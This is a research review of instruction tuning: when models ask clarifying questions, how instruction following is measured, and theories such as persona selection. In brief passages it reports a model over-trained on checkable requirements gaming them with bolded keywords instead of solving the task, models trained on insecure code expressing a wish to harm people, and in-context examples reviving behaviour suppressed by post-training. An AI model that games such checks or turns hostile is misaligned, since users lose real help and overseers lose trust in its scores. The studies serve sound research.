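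The researchers also tested whether a model trained only on programming conversations would ask about ambiguous questions on other subjects. It asked about 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but also about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model not only asked more often but also got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. It's unclear whether the starting model was the base Llama or the instruction-tuned release, so this is not a clean comparison of base and tuned models.

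More recent work rewards the decision to ask and the content of the question separately. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training rewards or penalizes the decision to ask depending on whether the request was ambiguous. It also rewards questions according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

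A model can learn very well when to ask a question in a narrow setting if its training data show exactly when to do so. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant. An instruction-tuned model with no further training chose the right object 78.2% of the time, slightly less than when it never asked (79.2%). Most of its questions were offers of other help, such as adding an item to the cart. After supervised training on the choices of an ideal questioner, it asked in every ambiguous case and never in a clear one. The model learned when to ask from these direct examples rather than from general instruction tuning, but few ordinary requests come with such reliable labels.

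### Questions that models notice but don't raise

A model may fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these failures with 1,000 factual questions, such as who played Annie, a role with different actresses in different films. Ten tuned models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives five of the results, all from tests without retrieved background text.

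| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led the model to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it because training rewards direct answers. The second column weakens the claim that models often recognise ambiguity. Qwen2.5-7B labelled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so it barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did distinguish them to some extent, with gaps of about 24 points, but still hardly ever asked for clarification. Giving the models relevant passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

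The setting also matters. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations by how far a model falls short of the best possible policy for asking and answering. GPT-4.1 ranked second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on one such measure, although it almost never asked questions in Su and Cardie's test. A benchmark built around clarification may make it clearer that questions are welcome. The study also found that simple prompts can greatly change a model's policy, and that high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy.

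A model that decides to ask a clarifying question still has to find the right one. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) removed one necessary fact from problems in logic, planning and school maths, so that a single question would make each solvable. Models had difficulty identifying that question even when they could solve the complete problem.

Models can often infer what a prompt leaves out without asking. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models satisfied 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement did not consistently help either, because requirements can conflict and models don't reliably follow long lists of them.

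### Agents with missing information

Wrong guesses matter more for agents, which may act on one many times before the user sees the result. How often agents ask for clarification varies widely by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude.

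*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to question a simulated user before a coding agent started work. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell with more questions, partly because they brought in irrelevant information.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 48 practical tasks, such as setting a directory's permissions. For each task they made the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which data source to use, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do. They ran each of five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context.

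Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. To correct for this, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. The last column shows the estimated success rate after this correction.

| Information given | Success | Estimated success if users had answered |
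|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The correction helped most when the goal was missing, presumably because an agent that doesn't know what to produce can easily tell that it needs to ask. Missing constraints were much harder to notice. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks but followed the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs. A careful person might ask before opening protected files, though it may seem unfair to score an agent against a rule nobody mentioned.

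OpenAI's two models had the highest success rates with complete information but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when information was unclear or missing. The ranking stayed the same after correcting for the penalty for asking questions, so that penalty doesn't explain their drop. Evidently, a model that follows complete requests well can still handle incomplete ones poorly.

The harness also affected how often agents asked. The average rate was 26.6% in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Huang and colleagues found that rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a model's training only partly determines whether it asks.

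### Where each ability comes from

Pretraining probably supplies most of what a model needs to choose a likely reading of an ambiguous request. During pretraining, a model learns that a letter to a landlord about a boiler is usually about a repair, and the response-tuning experiments suggest that base models already match responses to requests fairly well. But Tamkin's base model became much better at weighing competing readings after tuning on 272 examples, so tuning can improve the choice even when the model already has the necessary knowledge.

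The evidence that base models notice ambiguity is only indirect. Michael Zhang's team asked the base Llama-2-7B each question repeatedly and had GPT-4 write clarifying questions that would distinguish between its different answers. Training on these questions worked at least as well as training on questions based on answers that people had listed (with Llama-2-7B, the final scores were 28.3 and 25.9). The base model's varied answers therefore contained useful information about possible readings, though some of the variation must have come from not knowing the answer.

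Tuned models may have clearer internal signals of ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a few neurons are enough to indicate whether a question is ambiguous. Minder and colleagues' chat-only feature for missing information may be another such signal. None of these studies compares how well a base model and its tuned version notice ambiguity in the same requests. Such a comparison would need a measure that doesn't rely on the base model's ability to explain itself. Michael Zhang's team used instruction-tuned versions to reason about ambiguity from a prompt because base models behaved irregularly.

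Post-training most clearly affects when a model asks for clarification. Shaikh's base model could already produce clarifying questions, so tuning did not have to teach it how. But preference training made the questions less well timed, while rewards based on later turns made another model better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. The examples used for in-context alignment may also affect when a model asks. All three users in Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt get an immediate response, so a base model that copies the pattern is unlikely to ask anything.

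## How the measure of instruction following changes the answer

How much instruction tuning seems to add depends heavily on how researchers measure instruction following. In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, the untuned Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response to a request than to a mismatched one about 80% of the time, slightly more often than its tuned version did. But when both models wrote their own responses, a judge preferred the untuned model's only 2.4% of the time.

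Most studies measure instruction following in one of four ways. Researchers give a model a set of answers to choose from, compare its answer with a reference text, ask a judge which of two responses is better, or use a program to check whether a response meets a stated requirement.

### Choosing among given answers

The FLAN and T0 experiments relied largely on questions with a fixed list of answers. For a request $x$ with possible answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the researchers take the answer to which the model gives the highest probability,

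$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; p(y_i \mid x)$$

and count how often it is correct. Suppose a base model reads a boiler note followed by the question "Is this note polite?" and, to use invented numbers, gives "yes" a probability of 0.002 and "no" 0.001. The other 0.997 goes to further quiz questions and similar text. The model gets full marks, though if it wrote freely it would say "yes" only about once in 500 attempts.

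A base model therefore gets credit for what it knows and for any ability to tell which task the prompt describes, and learning to reply can't explain the gains from tuning in those early experiments. Experiments that gave older and newer models the same practice on MMLU showed that the format of the question still matters. The method doesn't work for open requests, such as writing a letter to a landlord, because nobody can list every acceptable response.

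### Overlap with a reference text

Yizhong Wang and colleagues had models write their answers freely in Super-NaturalInstructions, which they considered a more realistic test of unseen tasks. Their measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and in a reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, the model's answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the score out of 100 is

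$$100 \times \frac{2\ell}{m + n}$$

If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes" and stops, it scores 100. If it writes "yes" and then 19 words of a new exercise, it scores $100 \times 2/21$, or about 10, unless the researchers cut off the extra text first. Failing to stop can therefore remove most of the score on this measure, though it doesn't affect the score on a multiple-choice test.

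This helps explain why the untuned T5 scored barely higher than a baseline that copies the output of a random worked example. T5 may have learned many of the answers, but Kung and Peng found that most of a smaller untuned T5's answers to classification questions weren't on the list of permitted answers.

Overlap can also reward a model for copying its input. In tasks such as correcting grammar, the input shares most of its words with the right answer. This affected few tasks, since copying scored only 14.2 on average across the English tests. When crowd workers compared several models' answers with the references, their judgments correlated almost perfectly with ROUGE-L (0.998), but most of those tasks have short answers. On open questions, Lake and colleagues found that two answers by the same chat model shared only about a third of their word stems, so a good boiler note could score badly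 against a reference note.

### Preference between two responses

Open requests therefore usually call for a judge. On AlpacaEval, a model and a baseline model each respond to 805 requests. Another model reads both responses, $z_m$ and $z_b$, and gives a probability $f$ that the first is better. The win rate is the average:

$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

A model compared with itself gets 50. The score reflects all of a model's abilities at once, along with its style, so a low score doesn't show what the model lacks. Hewitt and colleagues reduced the base model's deficit with three handwritten rules, which affected only where it ended its response, how often it repeated itself and how likely it was to use 15 particular words.

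The LIMA paper measured how often judges agree, giving a pair of judges one point when they made the same choice and half a point when only one of them called a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% with one another and 78% with GPT-4, so GPT-4 can stand in for a crowd worker fairly well. But two judges can agree because they like the same style, even if neither has noticed a mistake.

### A judge and a maths test that disagree

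Raghavendra and colleagues found a case where the choice of measure reverses the result. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems with solutions, then gave both the same maths test. They repeated the comparison with questions that take more than one step to answer. GPT-4o compared each pair of responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper and picked the better one or neither.

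| Test | Correct, tuned on LIMA | Correct, tuned on the task | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

If the judge compared the same responses that were scored for accuracy, we can calculate the minimum share of problems on which it chose a wrong answer over a right one. The maths-tuned version scored 31.8 points higher on accuracy, so it must have been the only one with the correct answer on at least 31.8% of the problems. The judge preferred the maths-tuned version on 0.24% of all problems and the LIMA version on 84.4%. Since 31.8% and 84.4% add up to 116.2%, the judge must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16.2% of all problems.

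The maths-tuned version's format probably made the judge less likely to prefer it. Its training solutions are terse. Each step is a small question followed by two asterisks and the answer, and the solution ends with four hash marks and a number. The training answers for the multi-step questions read more like chat, with phrases such as "Let's answer this step-by-step" and "The final answer is". That may be why the judge's preferences matched the accuracy scores there, although GPT-4o may also be better at spotting wrong facts than wrong sums. The multi-step test had only 100 questions, but its result shows that preference and accuracy don't always conflict.

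Accuracy can also depend on format. A program that marks maths answers has to find the final number, which is easy after four hash marks and harder in a paragraph of prose. Some of the 32-point gap may come from correct answers that the program failed to find. This is less of a concern for the multi-step questions, because GPT-4o marked those against an answer key. A model given the correct answer can judge correctness, which it may not try to do when asked only which response is better.

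The win rate suggests that LIMA's general examples are all a model needs, even for maths, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but the accuracy scores suggest that they achieve less than a third of what the same number of maths examples can. Neither score shows whether the maths examples taught the model new skills or brought out ones it already had.

### What judges reward

Human raters make similar mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned base models on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The raters had noticed a real improvement, since the tuned models followed instructions far better than their base models. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to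 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The models had copied ChatGPT's style very closely. When ChatGPT used a list, the tuned model also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second ChatGPT response. Asked about two reinforcement learning methods, the tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. GPT-4's preferences matched those of the crowd workers, so replacing a model judge with non-expert humans wouldn't solve the problem.

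The measure may also explain part of the fall in the knowledge score. The test counts only exact matches with short reference answers, so it can mark a correct but chatty answer wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational tuning conflicts with such benchmarks. When they instead tuned the model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score rose to 27. They still favor the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities. Their two measures support different halves of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The ratings make a little tuning look sufficient, and the knowledge test suggests that general tuning adds few facts.

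Length is the easiest preference to measure. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared a version of GPT-4 with its own ordinary responses. It won 22.9% of comparisons when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted an equation to the judge's choices:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

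Here $q$ is the predicted chance that the model beats the baseline, $\theta$ is the model's general advantage, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request. The lengths of the model's and baseline's responses are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in length matters less. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

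After the correction, GPT-4's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of models also correlated more closely with the one from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses (0.98, up from 0.94). That increase was not quite statistically significant, and Arena voters may also be swayed by style. Hewitt and colleagues used corrected win rates, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain the base model's 2.4%.

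The correction leaves other preferences in place. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked model judges to rate responses on five qualities as well as overall. Across the models tested, the overall rating had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. Good models tend to do well on several qualities at once, so these figures alone don't show which qualities determined the judges' overall ratings.

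In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers altered the responses of their top-scoring model and had a judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%, compared with 63% for compressing the responses and 96% for making their tone obnoxious and sarcastic. The comparison isn't even, because one wrong fact is a smaller change than a new tone throughout. But a user who needs the right answer would surely object more to a wrong fact than to a short response.

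Feuer and colleagues then compared many published tuning sets by testing versions of Llama-3-8B trained on them. They scored each version with the judge and with 19 benchmarks that have known answers. Versions trained on larger sets tended to score higher on the benchmarks, especially for instruction following, but not with the judge. They present this as evidence against LIMA's "less is more". The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because the sets differed in content as well as size. The table shows their results for three tuning sets, before and after preference training.

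| Tuning set | Instruction-following benchmarks, before and after | Judge's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix, 330,000 examples | 43.8, 44.5 | 4.3, 12.4 |
| UltraChat, 200,000 examples | 41.4, 39.4 | 9.2, 13.8 |
| Magpie, 450,000 examples | 36.6, 38.5 | 18.0, 40.8 |

The three sets rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Preference training greatly raised the judge's scores, but none of its effects on the instruction-following benchmarks exceeded the margin of error. A study that used only the judge's scores would conclude that preference training matters a great deal for following instructions.

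### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval, presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, to test instruction following without judges. It uses 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, including word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas, and a response entirely in capitals. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more of these instructions. The benchmark leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people can disagree about whether a response meets them.

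A program calculates the share of individual requirements a model meets and the share of prompts for which it meets them all. In 2023 GPT-4's strict scores on these measures were 83.6% and 76.9%. For the loose scores, the program also checks versions of the response with asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, and counts a requirement as met if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but a response that was too long can also pass.

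A base model can meet some requirements by accident. For example, one that rambles will pass "at least 400 words" and fail "at most 100". Researchers often don't test untuned models on such requirements. Pyatkin and colleagues left out their base models' starting scores because those models had no chat template. Measuring only after tuning can show what more training adds, but not what the base model could already do.

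Results for small tuning sets also differ between IFEval and preference tests. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for choosing a small, high-quality part of a tuning set. Training on the chosen examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full set did best on IFEval. The paper suggests that following exact instructions depends more on covering enough kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example.

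By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained for its 25 types of instruction, so they built IFBench, which adds 58 new types to 300 unpublished requests from real users. Leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. By 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

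Models may have improved at following unfamiliar requirements, or developers may have trained on requirements closer to those in IFBench, which are now public. Pyatkin's team found that models trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on values outside that range than models trained on the range used in the test.

One of the team's results seems to favour pretraining. After reinforcement learning on checkable instructions, models that started from a base model did better on IFBench than those that had already been through instruction tuning. Qwen2.5 scored 53.7 when it started from the base model and 45.9 when it started from the tuned one. Llama 3.1 scored 54.1, and its tuned version, Tülu 3, scored 44.6. However, the models without prior instruction tuning also learned to reason at length before answering, which may explain the difference.

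### Whether literal requirements measure intent

A program that checks a word limit tests only part of what a user wants. If a tenant asks for a note about a boiler in fewer than 50 words, the program can pass a note addressed to the wrong person and fail a 52-word note that the tenant would probably accept. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, so any short answer passes, even if it names the wrong person.

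Training on such checks can widen the gap between the score and what the user wants. One of Pyatkin's prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, and requires the answer to include at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. A model trained too heavily on the requirements kept repeating the keywords in bold and never worked out the price.

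The team measured the effect by removing the requirements from the prompts and asking GPT-4.1 how well each response answered what was left. Responses from before the training scored higher, although they met fewer requirements. The researchers then tried adding a point to the reward when a separate reward model also liked the response, and taking off half a point when it didn't. This gave a compromise:

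| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on requirements | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for requirements only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for requirements and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Most of the gain on IFBench disappeared once the model also had to give a good response. Much of that gain evidently came from prioritizing the requirement over the task. Pyatkin and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their requirements may seem contrived and that users often want things that a program can't easily verify.

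Other researchers therefore combine programs with model judges. *VerIF* trains models with a program that checks length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model that checks content and style. Removing the reasoning model lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7, even though a program does all the marking on IFEval. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports scores on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench. In FollowBench, a model judges requirements about content, situation and style that get harder step by step. WildBench gives the judge a separate, manually checked list of criteria for each of 1,024 user requests. According to *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes it harder for the judge to take shortcuts.

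Such lists help a judge focus on the task, but someone still has to decide in advance what the user wanted. Following checkable instructions is good evidence that a model can read a stated requirement and control its output. It is much weaker evidence that the model can infer what the user wants but doesn't state, which the benchmarks with missing information test more directly.

The table shows which position in the dispute each measure tends to favour.

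| Measure | Position it tends to favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given answers | The base model already had the ability | The model never has to start or end a reply |
| Overlap with a reference text | Tuning builds the ability | Tuned models stop in time and match the form of the reference |
| Preference, untuned model against tuned | Tuning builds the ability | Rambling and repetition lose comparisons even if the model understood the request |
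| Preference, lightly tuned model against heavily tuned | Tuning selects a format | A few examples can teach the style judges like, and judges overlook many errors |
| Correct answers to maths problems | Tuning builds the ability | Scores keep rising after the format has settled |
| Checkable instructions | Tuning builds the ability | Larger and more varied training sets keep helping, and untuned models seldom take the test |

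## Theories of what tuning adds to a pretrained model

Tuning on a thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant, but scores on many tasks keep rising with far more. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what tuning adds. The first is that prompts and tuning help a model infer what kind of document it is continuing. The second is that they select a character whose words the model then predicts. The third and most exact is a measure of how many bits of information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score, whatever the mechanism.

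### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why worked examples help a model that nobody trained to learn from examples. They argue that predicting text well already requires guessing what kind of document it comes from. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has picked up this pattern continues with "Polish". If $c$ is a kind of document, the model's prediction is

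$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each example in the prompt is evidence about $c$. Suppose that after the request for a boiler note, a base model assigns a 99% probability to the text being a list of writing exercises and 1% to it being a help page, where a good answer follows every request. The model writes a suitable note 90% of the time on a help page and never in a list of exercises. If a request with its answer is 20 times as likely on a help page as in a list of exercises, each worked example multiplies the odds of a help page by 20.

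| Worked examples in the prompt | Chance of a help page | Chance of a suitable note |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |

Tuning fits the same scheme if it changes the starting odds. Training that raised the chance of a help page from 1% to 99% would have the same effect as the three examples.

Prompts made of several examples differ from ordinary documents, which rarely jump from, say, a biography of Einstein to one of Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that a model still infers the right kind of document as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about it than these unnatural joins obscure. Inputs and outputs both carry such information, which may be why Zhao and colleagues could remove the questions from a three-example prompt with little loss. Answers in an assistant's style already identify the kind of document,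 whereas mismatched questions and answers are unlikely in any helpful document.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language in which each document followed one of five sets of rules. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Examples didn't help when all the pretraining documents followed the same rules, or when the prompt followed rules absent from pretraining. The theory predicts the second failure, since a prompt can only select something the model has learned.

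A model that learned an entirely new task from a few examples would count against Xie and colleagues' account. In practice it is hard to tell whether a task is entirely new, and they allow that a model might recombine familiar parts.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a more direct test of whether in-context learning is Bayesian in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Suppose a model has seen a series of coin tosses and gives heads a 70% chance. It then draws the next toss from its own prediction and adds it to the series. If the model is Bayesian, its new estimate may be higher or lower depending on the toss, but the average over possible tosses must still be 70%. Language models violated this condition, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

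This result doesn't rule out the looser claim that examples shift a model towards one kind of document. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that a formula derived from Bayesian learning accurately predicts when examples in a prompt bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. If tuning had cut the odds of some behaviour to one in a million, five examples that each multiply the odds by 20 would make it more likely than not.

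Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples to the tuning data and adding them to the prompt had opposite effects on follow-up answers, so tuning can't be just another way of supplying the same evidence as a prompt.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe tuning as a choice among characters. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a model has to represent the people in them, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier writers, going back to 2022.

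In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. If $x$ is a request, $y$ a response and $c$ a possible character, then

$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

In one theory, tuning a pretrained model on a response makes characters likely to give that response more probable and others less so. This would explain how a little tuning can affect requests unlike any in the tuning data. Pretraining text shows how competent, helpful people interpret requests, including what those requests leave unsaid, so a model that learns to predict such a person gets these habits together. The theory also fits response tuning, which trains on responses without the requests, because a response alone shows what sort of person wrote it.

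The best evidence comes from cases where narrow training had broad effects. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. Training on insecure code made models express a wish to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this effect, presumably because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

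Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a programming file, much as a base model might. Even in a heavily tuned model, the tendency to answer can depend on signs, such as chat formatting, that the Assistant is supposed to speak.

Two studies looked for directions in models' activations that correspond to roles or traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three tuned models to play 275 roles and found a direction that separates the default assistant from roles such as ghosts and bards. In base models, the same direction promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3. Usable directions appeared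 after 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones could still change the finished chat model's behaviour.

That is long before mid-training, so instruction data added there can't be the source. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits characters rather than installing them. This is only indirect evidence about following intent, because none of the four traits is the ability to understand a request. Humour also barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

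*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested the account by changing the pretraining. It reports that a model trained towards a desired persona from the first token scored 52.1% on a test of its values at the end of pretraining, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. The paper argues that pretraining instilled the values and post-training turned them into behaviour, but the special pretraining may instead have made the model quicker to learn those values during post-training.

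Marks and colleagues don't claim their account is complete, and one of their experiments counts against its strictest form. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The tuned model was writing the user's words, so tuning had changed more than the model's representation of the Assistant.

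The account that a tuned model simulates a character, the Assistant, is hard to refute. It allows post-training to teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, so evidence of such skills doesn't contradict it. It also allows for mistakes no person would make, which Marks and colleagues suggest happen when the model simulates the Assistant badly. The clearest counterevidence would be a skilful model whose behaviour outside its training data resembled no human or fictional character. They think this could become more likely as the amount of post-training grows.

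### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace words such as "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school maths, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ whose average score reaches $\delta$:

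$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, at no cost in length, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The information a pretrained model contains about a task is the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest program that does it with the model. Without a model, a program that writes good notes about a boiler would have to contain English and a good deal about heating and landlords. With one, it might need only a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks that require a long program without a pretrained model require only a short one with it.

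No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. If someone finds a 5,000-bit program that scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, though an undiscovered 500-bit program might do as well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also couldn't estimate the complexity without a model, so they can't say how much information a model contains.

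This makes the evidence one-sided. Finding a short program supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't refute it.

### Prompts, examples and weights on one scale

Each program is a Python script together with any data it loads. Standard software libraries are free, like the model. The three usual arguments for the hypothesis become three ways of writing such a program:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt, unpacks it and puts it before every request. The model's own predictions do the compressing, so a token with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with an even chance costs one bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs about ten.
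- **Small datasets.** The program stores training examples compressed in the same way. When it runs, it trains the model on them and then answers the requests.
- **Small weight changes.** The program stores a set of added weights, usually at 16 bits each.

If LIMA's 750,000 tokens took two bits each, they would take 1.5 million bits in total, or about 190 kilobytes. Ten million added weights would take 160 million bits. Examples can therefore describe a change in far fewer bits than the changed weights can. BitDelta, a method from 2024, compresses the effect of tuning to about one bit per weight, which is still 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The largest training set in the experiments, for maths, takes about 30 million bits.

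Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the best score at each program length. Prompting scored best at the shortest lengths, training on examples at medium lengths, and adding weights at the longest.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school maths test GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, and in such programs the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If these two programs also used prompts, each prompt added only a few hundred bits. The count is low partly because a model compresses text well when the text resembles the model's pretraining data.

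The models came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's mid-training, so the instruction data in mid-training can't explain these results.

### What pretraining and post-training change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models with random weights, pretrained models and post-trained ones. These are their results for Olmo3-7B:

| | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best score starting from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
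| Best score starting from the pretrained model | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Program length needed for that score | 5 million bits | 25 million bits |
| Length beyond which programs add little after post-training | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

Pretraining made high scores possible on both tests. The 26.6% score from random weights suggests that a model can satisfy some of IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, without understanding the request.

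IFEval, which tests instruction following, needed five times as many bits as GSM8K, which tests maths. This is surprising if following instructions is a matter of format and maths takes real skill. But both figures are upper bounds, so we can't tell from them which task is more complex. The training data also differed, because the team had to make its own IFEval examples using correct responses from a larger Olmo 3 model.

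The order also reversed for SmolLM3, which needed little more than 10 million bits for IFEval but about 50 billion for its best maths score. Fifty billion bits is roughly enough to store all 3 billion of the model's weights at 16 bits each, so the program amounted to a new copy of the model.

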